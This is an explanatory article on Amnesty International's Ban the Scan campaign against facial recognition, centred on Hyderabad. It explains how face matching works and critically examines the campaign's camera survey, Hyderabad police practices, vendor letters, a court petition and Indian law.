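# Matt Mahmoudi and the campaign for a global ban on facial recognition: Hyderabad and beyond

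## How a New York campaign became a call for a worldwide ban

Ban the Scan is a campaign by the human rights organisation Amnesty International against facial recognition, software that turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. Amnesty opened the campaign in New York City in January 2021 and took it to Hyderabad, the capital of the south Indian state of Telangana, that November. It wants governments everywhere to prohibit facial recognition for mass surveillance, by which it means monitoring people in bulk without reasonable grounds to suspect them individually of wrongdoing.

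Matt Mahmoudi, an Amnesty researcher on artificial intelligence and human rights, has spoken for the campaign since its launch. He wrote his doctorate at Cambridge on smart cities and digital border control, and the University of Cambridge's *Dr Matthew Mahmoudi, CDH* lists him as an assistant professor in digital humanities. His book *Migrants in the Digital Periphery* came out in 2025. Pool's interview for the New Books Network, *Matt Mahmoudi, "Migrants in the Digital Periphery"*, presents it as an account of how technology companies, hostile migration policy and racial capitalism together push border control into migrants' daily lives. In November 2025 Amnesty gave his title as Researcher & Advisor on AI and Human Rights. Just Security's *Matt Mahmoudi* also lists him as interim head of Amnesty's Silicon Valley Initiative. Foxglove's *Matt Mahmoudi, Advisory Council* omits that post but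 includes his Cambridge professorship and Amnesty research post among other affiliations. Neither biography is dated, so it is unclear whether he held the interim post in 2026.

### How the software finds a match

The software first scans the picture and draws a box around each region that resembles a face. It then rotates and scales the contents of each box so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network trained on very large sets of photographs converts the result into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. Training makes the network produce similar templates for two photographs of the same person and less similar ones for photographs of different people. The individual numbers don't correspond to features such as the width of a nose, and the list is useful only as a whole.

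To compare two faces, the program computes a similarity score for their templates. It often does this by treating each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and taking the cosine of the angle between them. For templates *a* and *b* the score is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is near 1 when the templates are almost the same. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches with strangers who look like the people sought, but the system then misses more of the people sought, especially in bad light or at an angle.

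Verification, or one-to-one matching, makes a single comparison to check whether a face belongs to a specified person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with a whole database to find out who the person is. The system returns every stored face that scores above the threshold or, in some police tools, only the few highest-scoring faces for an officer to review. A list of the highest-scoring faces always includes someone, even when the person sought is not in the database.

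A larger database also makes false matches more likely. If two strangers' faces passed the threshold once in a million comparisons (an invented figure), a stranger who picked up a phone would have a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. If the same stranger's face were searched against a database of a million other people, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

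Police can run identification live, matching faces as a camera films them, or retrospectively, searching with stored pictures afterwards. To find one listed person, a live system must detect and convert every face in view, because it can't tell who is listed without comparing them. Checking 100,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 1,000 people takes 100 million comparisons, which would produce around 100 false alarms at the invented error rate above. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, cites European data protection guidelines for the view that processing a face seriously interferes with privacy, whether the match is right, wrong or absent. The effect on a passer-by may be very small if the computer deletes the template within a second and no officer ever sees it, but deletion depends on the operator's rules, and the same camera can keep everything if those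 rules change.

A retrospective facial recognition search compares a single photograph with the faces in a database, rather than scanning a crowd. Each time an officer runs a search, the people in the database are in effect put in a police line-up.

### From New York to Hyderabad and Hebron

Amnesty International had already called for a ban in June 2020, before it launched Ban the Scan. The launch release, *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*, announced a global campaign that would begin with New York and reach other parts of the world within the year. "From New Delhi to New York", Mahmoudi said in his statement, the technology turns people's identities against them. Amnesty had the partners and the cases to begin in New York.

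The partners included the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), the New York Civil Liberties Union, the city's Public Advocate and a state senator. They wanted a law against police use of facial recognition for mass surveillance in the city. Their leading case was Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser. In August 2020 dozens of officers came to his apartment to arrest him for allegedly assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone. A camera caught one of them holding a "Facial Identification Section Informational Lead Report" that matched Ingram's face to an Instagram photograph. This retrospective identification appears to have found the right man, but Amnesty objected to what the police used it for.

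In another New York dispute, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn fought their private landlord's plan to put facial recognition cameras in their buildings. In November 2019, the landlord told them it would not install the system.

The campaign launched in Hyderabad on 10 November 2021, according to Project Panoptic, a tracker of Indian facial recognition projects run by the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights organisation. Amnesty's partners there were the IFF and the free-expression group Article 19, and The Quint described Hyderabad as the second city in the world to get the campaign. Much as in New York, volunteers mapped cameras street by street. In *India* (2021), Amnesty International's release for the launch, Mahmoudi warned that the city was close to "total surveillance", and Amnesty extended its demand for a ban to cover private companies as well as police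 and other government agencies.

The campaign also changed how it applied pressure. New Yorkers could lobby their city council and comment on police policy under a local surveillance law. For Hyderabad, the partners offered a letter generator on the campaign site, Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad*. People in any country, including those with no vote in Telangana, could use it to ask vendors to stop selling facial recognition to Indian police.

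In May 2023 Amnesty International published *Automated Apartheid* (2023), with Mahmoudi as lead author, and presented it as part of the same global campaign. Its researchers had visited Hebron and East Jerusalem the year before. The report describes Red Wolf, an Israeli military system at Hebron checkpoints that scans Palestinians' faces, compares them with databases holding only Palestinians, enrols new faces and helps determine who may pass. Soldiers also carry Blue Wolf, an app that calls up the army's file on a person, and in East Jerusalem the police run Mabat 2000, a camera network that can match faces. The account of how Red Wolf works draws on residents and on soldiers' testimony from the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence. Amnesty acknowledged in *Israel/OPT* (2023) that its researchers could not say with certainty which companies supplied the software. When the report was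 published, Israel had not answered a letter Amnesty had sent less than two weeks earlier.

The index page of Amnesty International's campaign, *Ban the Scan*, lists only New York and Hyderabad as research locations, but the wider work has continued without new city sites. In *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights* (2026), a submission dated November 2025 to a United Nations expert, Amnesty International names Argentina alongside New York, Hyderabad and the Palestinian territories as places where it has documented abuses. It also objects to a Hungarian law that lets police use facial recognition against people at Pride marches. In March 2026, Amnesty International UK urged Police Scotland to drop its plans for the technology.

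The most detailed police records come from New York. Amnesty requested them in September 2020, the police department refused, S.T.O.P. and a law firm sued on Amnesty's behalf, and in 2022 a court ordered the department to hand over more than 2,700 documents. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) gives the first findings. Officers ran a search on a protester who had written "cops should die" online. They ran another on two men at a New Year's Eve celebration after someone reported that the pair were not dancing and that one had shouted into his phone in a Middle Eastern language. According to Amnesty and S.T.O.P., the department stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high. Mahmoudi said in the same release that the disclosures showed multiple instances of discrimination and abuse. The disclosures show that such searches took place, but the release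 gives no total number of searches, so it is impossible to tell how large a share of police use they made up.

### What one word covers

Amnesty International and its partners used the Hyderabad site to argue that the problem is global, presenting the city alongside five other places. In Detroit, two Black men had filed claims of false arrest. In China, the authorities used facial recognition to track and contain Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The Israeli government had hired the firm AnyVision to help with military surveillance in the West Bank. Ulaanbaatar, the Mongolian capital, was due to receive thousands of cameras capable of facial recognition, with Chinese funding, and New York had at least 15,000 cameras that could supply images to the software.

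These are different kinds of evidence. In Detroit, the software misidentified a man. A stricter threshold would help there, as would requiring officers to have other evidence before an arrest. Neither change would help a Uighur or a Palestinian, because a more accurate system tracks them better. The Ulaanbaatar entry reports a purchase but no use yet, and the New York figure measures what cameras could do. The partners also overstated one item. They wrote that facial recognition had "already" targeted the Atlantic Plaza Towers residents, although the landlord had abandoned the system two years earlier. By Amnesty International's own account, the landlord intimidated tenants with printed stills from ordinary surveillance cameras.

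Legal options differ just as much. The Detroit men could sue the police, and Amnesty could get a court to order the New York police to release files. In Hebron, where Palestinians live under Israeli military orders, an activist told Amnesty International's researchers that "there is no influence we can have on the system".

Still, the comparison is partly sound. In each place where the technology is already in use, an authority holds a database of faces, searches it without asking the people in it, and meets few of the obstacles that once slowed the identification of strangers. The partners' opening claim on the Hyderabad site, that the technology threatens rights both when it works and when it does not, accurately describes what the cases share. It leaves open whether one remedy suits both problems. The evidence of harm from errors has grown stronger since 2021. The Federation of American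 Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One of the men arrested, Christopher Gatlin, was jailed for 17 months.

Trade is probably the strongest reason to call the problem global. Amnesty found Chinese and Dutch cameras in East Jerusalem, Chinese money was to pay for cameras in Ulaanbaatar, and the vendors Amnesty questioned about India included the local arm of the Japanese company NEC. A city's ban on police use doesn't stop companies based there from selling the technology abroad, so the campaign has called for a ban that also covers exports since its New York launch.

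The partners also wrote that calls for bans had gained momentum in the Global North, where several jurisdictions had adopted permanent bans or moratoriums (halts until some condition, such as a new law, is met), but had found no traction in the Global South, including India. As examples from the North, they cited San Francisco, Boston, Portland and a limited ban in New York State's schools. They also said that two European Union countries, Belgium and Luxembourg, had "already banned the use of this technology within their jurisdictions".

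Frank Schuermans, who chairs Belgium's supervisory body for police information, said that police may use facial recognition software within a judicial investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian police may use facial recognition software, but not always*. Some uses were unlawful, however, and The Brussels Times' *Belgian police illegally used facial recognition software* reported that officers had broken the rules by using Clearview AI, a commercial face-search tool. Human rights groups were later still calling for an outright ban, while a justice minister had proposed a bill to allow real-time police use, according to The Brussels Times' *'Unacceptable risk': Human rights groups call for ban on real-time facial recognition*.

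The claim about Luxembourg is harder to verify. The law of 15 July 2021 in the Journal officiel du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg (2021) regulates police video surveillance in designated security zones, so any limit it puts on matching software would apply only to those cameras. The partners gave no source for their sentence. It may come from a popular infographic by Visual Capitalist, which listed Belgium and Luxembourg among three governments that "officially oppose" facial recognition, a much weaker claim than that they had banned it.

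Belgium has no national ban and Luxembourg's is unconfirmed, so the only confirmed bans in the Global North on the Hyderabad site are those in three American cities and one state's schools. New York, where the campaign began, was not one of the three cities, and in November 2025 Amnesty and S.T.O.P. were still asking the city council to pass a ban.

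## What Amnesty and its partners found in Hyderabad

By 2021 Hyderabad had a very large number of cameras, and its police were constructing a building to combine the feeds. Telangana also had more facial recognition projects than any other Indian state, by the IFF's count. Amnesty, the IFF and Article 19 cited these as reasons for concern about the city. Their investigation drew on a street survey of cameras, videos of officers photographing people, and letters to companies that sell the software.

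### Cameras, projects and the Command and Control Centre

Estimates of the number of cameras in Hyderabad vary about threefold. The Asian Age's *Hyderabad is 16th most surveilled city in the world* reported a July 2020 ranking by the British technology firm Comparitech, which gave the city nearly 300,000 cameras, or 30 for every 1,000 people. Amnesty relied on press coverage of such rankings. *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions* (Jain, 2022), an Associated Press investigation, put the figure at nearly 700,000 in and around the city. Comparitech now uses a figure of 900,000, or 79 per 1,000 people, the highest rate outside China. The firm warns that sources vary widely and that some cities' totals may include private cameras.

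The police's own count, from November 2025, is much lower, at about 166,000. It includes more than 16,000 police cameras, over 50,000 feeds from residents and businesses, and over 100,000 cameras under a public participation scheme called Nenu Saitham, according to Telangana Today's *Hyderabad police launch new protocol to maintain city’s 24/7 CCTV surveillance* (2025). Some of the gap is probably because the city force polices only part of the wider urban area. The rest may depend on whether a count includes shop cameras whose recordings officers have to request from the owner.

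The IFF's count of projects doesn't measure how many faces anyone searches. In February 2021 its tracker listed six projects in Telangana, four of them active, according to The News Minute's *Telangana has the largest number of facial recognition projects in India*. Only two belonged to police forces; the others belonged to the state election commission, the transport authority, the higher education council and Hyderabad's airport. Checking voters or air passengers is verification, not identification. A later IFF tally, cited in The Leaflet's *Will Facial Recognition Technologies hasten our descent to a mass surveillance State?*, gave Telangana eight of India's 113 systems, behind Maharashtra with 11 and Delhi with 10.

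The Command and Control Centre, in the Banjara Hills district, was still unfinished when the campaign arrived. Amnesty International wrote that it could reportedly process data from up to 600,000 cameras at once, with room for more. The figure comes from Biometric Update's *The intense surveillance of Hyderabad with facial recognition is bulking up*, which reported a 2020 forecast of 600,000 to 1 million feeds by the end of that year.

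Officials later claimed less. In a 2022 post quoted by The Wire, the government promised that the centre would process footage from 100,000 cameras in under a minute. Telangana Today reported that the state's home minister also said staff could view or analyse footage from around 100,000 cameras at once. According to OpenGov Asia (2022), the centre's CCTV room was expected to have access to about 922,000 cameras across the state. But access only means that an officer can call up a feed, not that anyone is watching it or that software is matching the faces in it.

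The centre opened on 4 August 2022 and cost $75 million. It houses the city police headquarters, the emergency call line, cybercrime and narcotics units, and a data centre where several departments monitor cameras and coordinate their work. It was running in June 2026, when the chief minister of another state, Meghalaya, toured it and said he would try to copy parts of it, according to Telangana Today's *Meghalaya CM Sangma praises Hyderabad ICCC, plans to adopt system back home* (2026). Officials have also used it to plan for the monsoon, and Telangana Today has reported a plan to connect it to the vehicle registration database.

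The wider network is still growing. Srinivas (2026), in *Anand Reviews Safe City Project, Focuses on AI, Smart Surveillance*, reported 2,306 working cameras under the government's Safe City project and another 862 being installed. The Deccan Chronicle reported that, the same month, the commissioner of neighbouring Cyberabad told officers to finish the network links between police stations and the central control system.

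### Mapping Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh

Volunteers from Telangana recorded the locations of readily visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh. The partners then drew an area of view around each camera and estimated how much of the surveyed ground at least one camera covered.

In Kala Pathar the volunteers surveyed 988,123.5 square metres, and the partners estimated that cameras covered at least 530,864 of them, which is 53.7%, as published. In Kishan Bagh the figures were 513,683 of about 764,207.9 square metres, which is 67.2%, but Amnesty published 62.7% on the campaign site and in its press release, and news reports repeated it. Somebody may have swapped the 2 and the 7, which would have understated the coverage the partners measured and so wouldn't have helped the campaign. If 62.7% is right, one of the areas must be wrong, because cameras would have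 covered only about 479,000 square metres.

Amnesty International's press release also slightly overstated the result by describing the percentages as shares of "the entire area" in the two neighbourhoods. On the campaign site, they are shares of the area that volunteers surveyed. The two surveyed areas total about 1.75 square kilometres in a metropolis of more than 11 million people. The partners called the neighbourhoods "sampled" but did not explain how they had picked them. Without a random sample of districts, nobody can extend the percentages to Hyderabad as a whole, because other areas may have more cameras or far fewer.

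Some of the mapped cameras may also have been broken. S.Q. Masood, a Hyderabad activist, obtained police figures showing that 4,402 of 10,597 cameras in public places (41.5%) were not working, according to NewsMeter's *Nearly 40% of CCTV cameras out of order in Hyderabad*. The Hindu reported that 255 of 485 were not working in the area of one police station, Balanagar. If a similar share of the mapped cameras were broken, real coverage would be lower than the published estimates, though by less than 41.5% where the views of neighbouring cameras overlap. The estimates could also be too low, because the volunteers must have missed some cameras, which is presumably why the partners wrote "at least".

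### What a camera can make out at 30 metres

The coverage figures depend heavily on the range the partners assumed for each camera. They inferred a radius of at least 30 metres from police documents they had found, which specified cameras of 2 megapixels or more. But a camera's range also depends on its lens, the light and any obstructions. Because area grows with the square of the radius, a camera with a range of 20 metres would cover only 44% as much ground. The specification was also for police cameras, whereas the volunteers mapped whatever cameras they could see from the street and may well have included some on shops and homes.

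Thirty metres may be a fair estimate of the cameras' range, but it is a poor guide to the distance at which they can identify anyone. A typical 2-megapixel picture is 1,920 pixels wide. A lens with an angle of view *θ* captures a scene 2*d* × tan(*θ*/2) wide at a distance *d*. With a 90-degree view at 30 metres, the scene is 60 metres wide, so each metre gets 1,920 / 60 = 32 pixels. A face 16 centimetres wide would span about 5 pixels, and the eyes, which the software uses to line up a face, would be about two pixels apart.

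The international standard for video surveillance, IEC 62676-4, sets the image detail an operator needs for different tasks. In the 2014 edition, in force when the volunteers did their mapping, identifying a person required 250 pixels per metre. According to the camera maker Hikvision, the 2025 edition raised that to 500, a level named "validate". Another manufacturer, Axis Communications, gives the equivalent as 80 pixels across a face. On the new scale, 32 pixels per metre falls between the two lowest levels, "overview" at 20 and "outline" at 40.

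A narrower lens or a sharper sensor helps, as these calculations show:

| Picture width and angle of view | Pixels per metre at 30 m | Pixels across a face at 30 m | Greatest distance for 500 pixels per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels, 90 degrees | 32 | 5 | 1.9 m |
| 3,840 pixels, 90 degrees | 64 | 10 | 3.8 m |
| 1,920 pixels, 30 degrees | 119 | 19 | 7.2 m |
| 1,920 pixels, 7.3 degrees | 500 | 80 | 30 m |

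The 7.3-degree lens meets the standard at 30 metres, but its view there is less than 4 metres wide, so it would cover only a thin strip of the street. The 90-degree lens covers a wide area but meets the standard only within 1.9 metres. On a pole 4 metres high, it would never be that close to the face of someone walking underneath.

Facial recognition software can return possible matches from faces smaller than the 80-pixel standard, though with more mistakes, and some of Hyderabad's cameras may be much better than the minimum in the police documents. People also walk towards cameras, and a camera needs only one good frame. The share of ground where a camera could supply a usable face was still probably well below 53.7% or 67.2%, but the survey doesn't include the lens and height measurements needed to work out how far below.

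Even in the wide view, at 32 pixels per metre, an adult is about 54 pixels tall, which is enough to see that someone is there and which way they are walking. An officer who already knows whom to look for might follow that person from one camera to the next. The survey is decent evidence of dense video surveillance in two places, which raises privacy questions even without facial recognition.

### Police officers with tablets

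Amnesty's Digital Verification Corps, a network of volunteers who check online footage, found the videos by searching Twitter and news sites. Dozens of clips, filmed between November 2019 and July 2021, appeared to show Hyderabad police using tablets to photograph people in the street while refusing to explain why. In some other cases police asked people, apparently at random, for fingerprints as well as a picture of their face. Clips from May 2021, during the pandemic, appeared to show officers telling people to take off their masks for the photograph.

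On the campaign site, Amnesty International called these "purported" incidents. In the press release, it dropped "purported" and described all of them as showing police asking people to remove masks. That can't be right for footage from November 2019, before the pandemic, so the site's account is more reliable.

Dozens of clips over 20 months show that the practice went beyond a single officer. They don't show how common it was, because people film and post the encounters that alarm them, and nobody knows how many others went unrecorded. The videos also don't show what happens to a picture after an officer takes it with a tablet. The partners argued that the photography itself broke a 1920 law on photographing prisoners, an objection that would apply even if the tablets only took photos.

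### Letters to five companies

In July 2021 Amnesty wrote to five companies about their facial recognition business in India, with 14 questions and a request for any human rights policies they had. The companies had done rather different things:

- IDEMIA had deployed VisionPass, a contactless system for controlling access to buildings during the pandemic.
- NEC India had reportedly supplied police in Surat, in the western state of Gujarat, in 2015, and had later won contracts at four airports.
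- Staqu had sold to police in at least eight states, including Uttar Pradesh, where police used facial recognition against people protesting a citizenship law.
- Vision-Box worked on paperless travel at Delhi's airport and was developing facial recognition for a digital health pass.
- INNEFU Labs had sold a system to the police in Delhi.

Amnesty did not identify any of the five as a supplier to Hyderabad's police, so the letters are evidence about the Indian market but not about who built the software used in the city. They fit Amnesty's demand for a ban that covers private companies and sales. The IFF's own demand, as stated in Project Panoptic (2021), was for a ban on use by government bodies, the police and security agencies.

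Only INNEFU replied. It wrote that the agency using a product was "not under any obligation" to follow the vendor's terms and conditions, but did not answer the 14 questions. After an earlier letter from Amnesty in September 2020, the company had said that it had no stated human rights policy and followed Indian laws and guidelines.

Amnesty judged the companies by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by businesses, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims must have access to a remedy. A company's responsibility includes publishing a human rights policy and carrying out due diligence, which means finding out what harm its business could do, acting to prevent or reduce it, checking whether that worked and telling others about it.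 The responsibility exists independently of national law and extends to harm directly linked to a company's products through its customers, even if the company did not cause it. The principles are not a treaty, and Amnesty could not have taken the five companies to court for breaching them.

INNEFU's answer was inadequate by this standard. A vendor may have little control over a police force after the sale, but under the principles it should consider that beforehand, use whatever influence it has (in the contract, for example), and consider ending the relationship if it has none. Following Indian law is not enough, particularly when the complaint is that India has no law regulating the technology.

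The other four are harder to judge. Amnesty International concluded that all five had "failed to demonstrate" that they were dealing with the risks. That wording is careful and fair, since the principles ask companies to be ready to explain themselves when people raise concerns on behalf of those affected. But a company that ignores a letter may still have a policy. A door-entry system also gives much less reason for concern than software that police use on protesters.

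### From cameras and tablets to facial recognition

The investigation showed that cameras were dense in two neighbourhoods, that police were photographing people in the street, and that most of the vendors would not answer questions. The partners inferred that facial recognition was being used with the cameras and the tablets, or soon would be. Amnesty International called the state's network "facial recognition-capable", but that is true of almost any camera that can take a clear picture of a face, so the term is little evidence of whether anyone has connected the software.

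Mahmoudi made a stronger claim about the cameras than about the tablets. In Hyderabad, he said, it was "almost impossible to walk down the street without risking exposure to facial recognition". The survey strongly supports a narrower claim about exposure to cameras in Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh, where they cover more than half the ground and someone walking through can hardly avoid them. But Mahmoudi was describing facial recognition across the whole city. The word "risking" makes his claim less definite, but the volunteers recorded where cameras were and could not tell what software was behind them.

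Later reporting supports part of his claim. Jain, who got rare access to the police's operations in 2022, described a system that could switch to any available camera near a reported crime and use facial recognition to scan the footage for known criminals. The police have denied that the cameras and the software are linked. Jain also reported, citing the police commissioner, that the city had bought "several hundred" facial recognition cameras, on the order of one in a thousand of the nearly 700,000 total. If both parts of Jain's account are right, a pedestrian in 2022 was unlikely to pass a dedicated facial recognition camera on an ordinary street, but police could search footage from other cameras if it showed their face clearly enough.

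Mahmoudi was more careful about the tablets. He said Amnesty was "concerned" that the practice of stopping and photographing people "could be used for facial recognition". This has held up better than his claim about the streets, and he could probably have put it more strongly. The police app TSCOP searches photographs against a national database of offenders, wanted people and missing people. The Leaflet dates it to 2018, before the earliest of the videos. The state gave police officers more than 6,000 tablets with apps that included facial recognition, according to the Daily Dot. In January 2022, two months after the campaign launched in the city, an official showed Jain's team how the app worked by scanning a female reporter's face. Within seconds it returned five possible matches from the state's criminal database, three of them men.

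The police had facial recognition on their handheld devices, and it could produce absurd results, but it is still unknown whether the officers in any particular video ran a search. According to The Wire, police stopped Masood, the activist who later obtained the figures on broken cameras, in May 2021 and photographed him using TSCOP, but never told him what they had done with the picture.

The Hyderabad police have since moved some way towards the total surveillance Mahmoudi warned about, and they have been open about it. In August 2026, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres* (Farooq, 2026) reported that the city force was about to introduce mobile command vehicles that count the people in a crowd and identify offenders by their faces. The commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, named rallies, religious processions and protests as places to use them. That would be live identification of people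 in a crowd, which the partners could only infer in 2021. However, the vehicles had not yet entered service, and the commissioner gave no figures for their accuracy.

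## How Indian police and courts have responded

When Amnesty's campaign reached Hyderabad in November 2021, the city's police commissioner, Anjani Kumar, refused to comment. But Mahesh Bhagwat, who then ran the neighbouring Rachakonda force, one of three that police the metropolis, defended the cameras. In ThePrint's *Amnesty flags CCTV surveillance 'risk' in Hyderabad*, he said India doesn't have enough officers to be everywhere, so for his force "one CCTV is equal to 100 policemen". He credited cameras with most crime detection and said they exposed false complaints and helped when there was no direct witness.

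This is a reasonable argument for cameras but does little to justify facial recognition, since an officer can watch a recording of a robbery without face-matching software. The 2013 state law that Bhagwat also cited is about cameras too. It requires establishments where more than 100 people gather to install them and give the authorities access to the footage.

### What the 2020 figures measure

ThePrint reported that in 2020 the police detected 4,490 cases through camera footage. In Indian police usage, "detected" roughly means "solved". Facial recognition apps matched about 154 of the 1,511 photographs of suspects that the police had, or 10%.

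A match rate of 10% may sound like a failure, but it could come from a very good system or a useless one. Let *p* be the share of the 1,511 suspects who were in the database, *r* the share of those whom the software found, and *f* the share of the remaining suspects whom it wrongly matched to somebody else. Then, ignoring suspects who were in the database but got matched to the wrong entry,

match rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

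A 10% match rate does not show how accurate the software was. If 10% of the suspects were in the database, the software could have found all of them with no false matches. If half were in the database, it could have found only a fifth of those and missed the rest. If none were, all 154 matches were false. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who the suspects really were, which the police did not publish.

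The figure doesn't measure benefit either, which would require knowing how many matches led officers to the right person and how many of those people they would have found anyway. The 4,490 camera cases have a similar problem, since some would have had witnesses or other evidence.

Police also reported that crime in the state fell by 6% in 2020 and that conviction rates rose by 19%. But pandemic lockdowns kept people at home that year, and without a comparison to similar places with fewer cameras, the fall is very weak evidence that surveillance reduced crime.

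### S.Q. Masood's petition

Hyderabad activist S.Q. Masood brought the first Indian court case against police facial recognition. In May 2021, during a partial lockdown, two officers stopped him near Shahran Market, told him to take off his mask and photographed him with a tablet. He objected, and they gave no reason. According to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*, Masood, who is Muslim and has worked with minority groups, feared that the software could match him wrongly and that police would then harass him. He sent the police chief a legal notice, got no answer and went to court. The Internet Freedom Foundation helped draft the petition, according to its *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT*.

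The Telangana High Court issued notice on 3 January 2022, meaning only that it asked the state and the police to respond. Reports differ on when Masood filed. MediaNama gives January 2022, but Context, in an article that appears to date from that month, wrote that he had filed "last month". December 2021 is more likely because the court took up the case so early in January. Bar and Bench dates the photograph to May 2019, which must be a mistake, because people in Hyderabad were not yet wearing masks for a lockdown.

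Masood's main argument rests on *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, the 2017 judgment in which nine Supreme Court judges held that privacy is a fundamental right. Under the Puttaswamy test, an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Proportionality depends partly on whether the measure serves the aim and whether something less intrusive would work.

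On the first requirement, Masood argued that no law authorises police facial recognition, and that a law restricting a fundamental right must set out when the state may restrict it and what safeguards apply. Catching criminals is a legitimate aim, but he called the benefits unproven and said they could not make up for the missing law. On proportionality, he argued that the state must show that it has probable cause and that its use of the technology is targeted and narrow, whereas the police appeared to be using it for mass surveillance. He also argued that the technology violates the constitution's guarantee of equality, because the software makes errors that are associated with bias against marginalised groups.

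The petitioner's best argument is probably the lack of a law governing facial recognition, since the court could decide that point without knowing how well the software works. He had less evidence for his other arguments, because the authorities had declined his requests for information and his petition relied on news reports.

Masood asked the court to prohibit facial recognition in Telangana for any purpose, and to suspend it while the case was pending. His request goes further than Amnesty's demand, which concerns mass surveillance. No later order or judgment in the case appears to be public, so it is probably still pending almost five years after he filed it.

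### The police affidavit

In January 2022, C.V. Anand, by then Hyderabad's police commissioner, told reporters that the police did not infringe anyone's privacy because "we are not barging into anybody's house to take pictures". This is a weak legal argument, because the lead opinion in *Puttaswamy* rejected the idea that people give up their privacy merely by being in a public place.

Anand's sworn answer to the High Court was more careful. According to MediaNama, he called facial recognition a "standalone tool" that helps investigators prevent crime and identify suspects, habitual offenders and missing people. Officers compare a photograph only with the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), a national police database. The database includes people who have been arrested as well as people who have been convicted, so a match does not show that someone has committed a crime.

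Anand denied mass tracking. He wrote that officers use the tool on people who are moving under suspicious circumstances or are likely to be involved in a crime, and that the system has no mechanism for following the public at large. But he did not explain what makes someone suspicious, and nobody has reported any ground for suspecting Masood. In the affidavit, he also defended street checks in 2021 by saying the state's Covid-19 rules required them. A mask rule gives police a reason to stop someone without a mask, but it is hard to see how it justifies making someone take a mask off for a photograph.

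Anand also denied in the affidavit that police use the system "covertly and non-consensually". Masood's account contradicts this, at least on consent to being photographed. Anand wrote that there were "adequate safeguards" against unchecked collection of pictures, but did not list them. A police official had said in 2021 that officers delete a picture if it matches nobody, but the person in the picture has no way to check.

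Anand wrote that facial recognition was not linked to the camera network, except that investigators could match camera footage with the facial recognition database in specific cases. That exception matters more than the general denial because it lets police run retrospective searches on the footage.

The affidavit also supports Mahmoudi's concern about the tablets, since it confirms that officers match photographs of people they consider suspicious. But it contradicts his warning about the city's streets if he meant live matching.

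At the force's annual press meeting in December 2022, Anand said that the police did not use facial recognition "as it amounts to human rights violation", according to Jha (2023), in *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it*. Taken literally, this contradicted his own affidavit, which had just defended the force's facial recognition app. He may have meant live recognition on street cameras, which would fit what he had told the court, but the reported remark is too short to tell.

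In October 2026 Anand, now the head of Telangana's police, launched Android apps that search more than 980,000 photographs and return a match in about 15 seconds (MK, 2026, *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app*). The police presented the apps as an aid for checking identities in the field.

The denial of mass tracking has also become less credible. The command vehicles that Hyderabad's police announced in August 2026 have software that tracks people across several cameras and raises an alert when a listed person appears, according to Farooq. Staff were sending those alerts to nearby officers by WhatsApp, and a deputy commissioner, Avinash Kumar, said the force would automate the messages "so that the human element is also removed". Bhagwat, who had compared one camera to 100 officers, was the city's commissioner by November and was due to decide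 on a pilot for an "AI-powered" police station, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad Police Stations To Turn Smart With Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Whom the police may photograph

Anand's affidavit cited three sources of legal authority. The first, section 149 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, let an officer step in to prevent an offence serious enough for arrest without a warrant, but did not mention photographs or databases. The other two were the Identification of Prisoners Act 1920 and the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, which replaced it in August 2022.

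Amnesty and its partners had relied on the 1920 Act to argue that the street photography was illegal, and the IFF read it as allowing police to photograph only people they had arrested or whom a court had convicted. That reading is sound, because the Act dealt with people convicted of, or arrested for, offences that carried at least a year of rigorous imprisonment, and with people whom a court had ordered to give security for good behaviour. A magistrate could order a photograph of someone else for an investigation only if police had arrested that person in connection with it. Section 3, which Anand cited, concerned convicts, so it could not cover a man whom officers had only stopped in the street.

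The 2022 Act is much broader. Section 3 lets police take "measurements" from anyone convicted of or arrested in connection with any offence, held in preventive detention, or ordered to give security for good behaviour or keeping the peace. Measurements include photographs, fingerprints, iris scans and biological samples, although many people under arrest may refuse to give the samples. Section 5 lets a magistrate order anyone to give measurements if that would help an investigation, and no longer requires that the person has been arrested. The National Crime Records Bureau can keep the records for 75 years. If a person with no previous conviction is acquitted or released without trial, the Bureau must destroy their records once all appeals are over, unless a court directs otherwise.

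Even so, the Act does not expressly authorise police to match faces in public. It does not mention facial recognition, and section 3 does not cover a passer-by who has not been arrested. Section 4 lets the Bureau process its records against other crime records and share them with police forces. A government lawyer could argue that this covers comparing a stored photograph with camera footage. At most, that argument would allow police to hold and use the stored photograph. They would still need a legal basis for extracting a template from every other face in the footage.

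In any case, the police can't use the new Act to justify photographing Masood, because they did so in May 2021, more than a year before it came into force.

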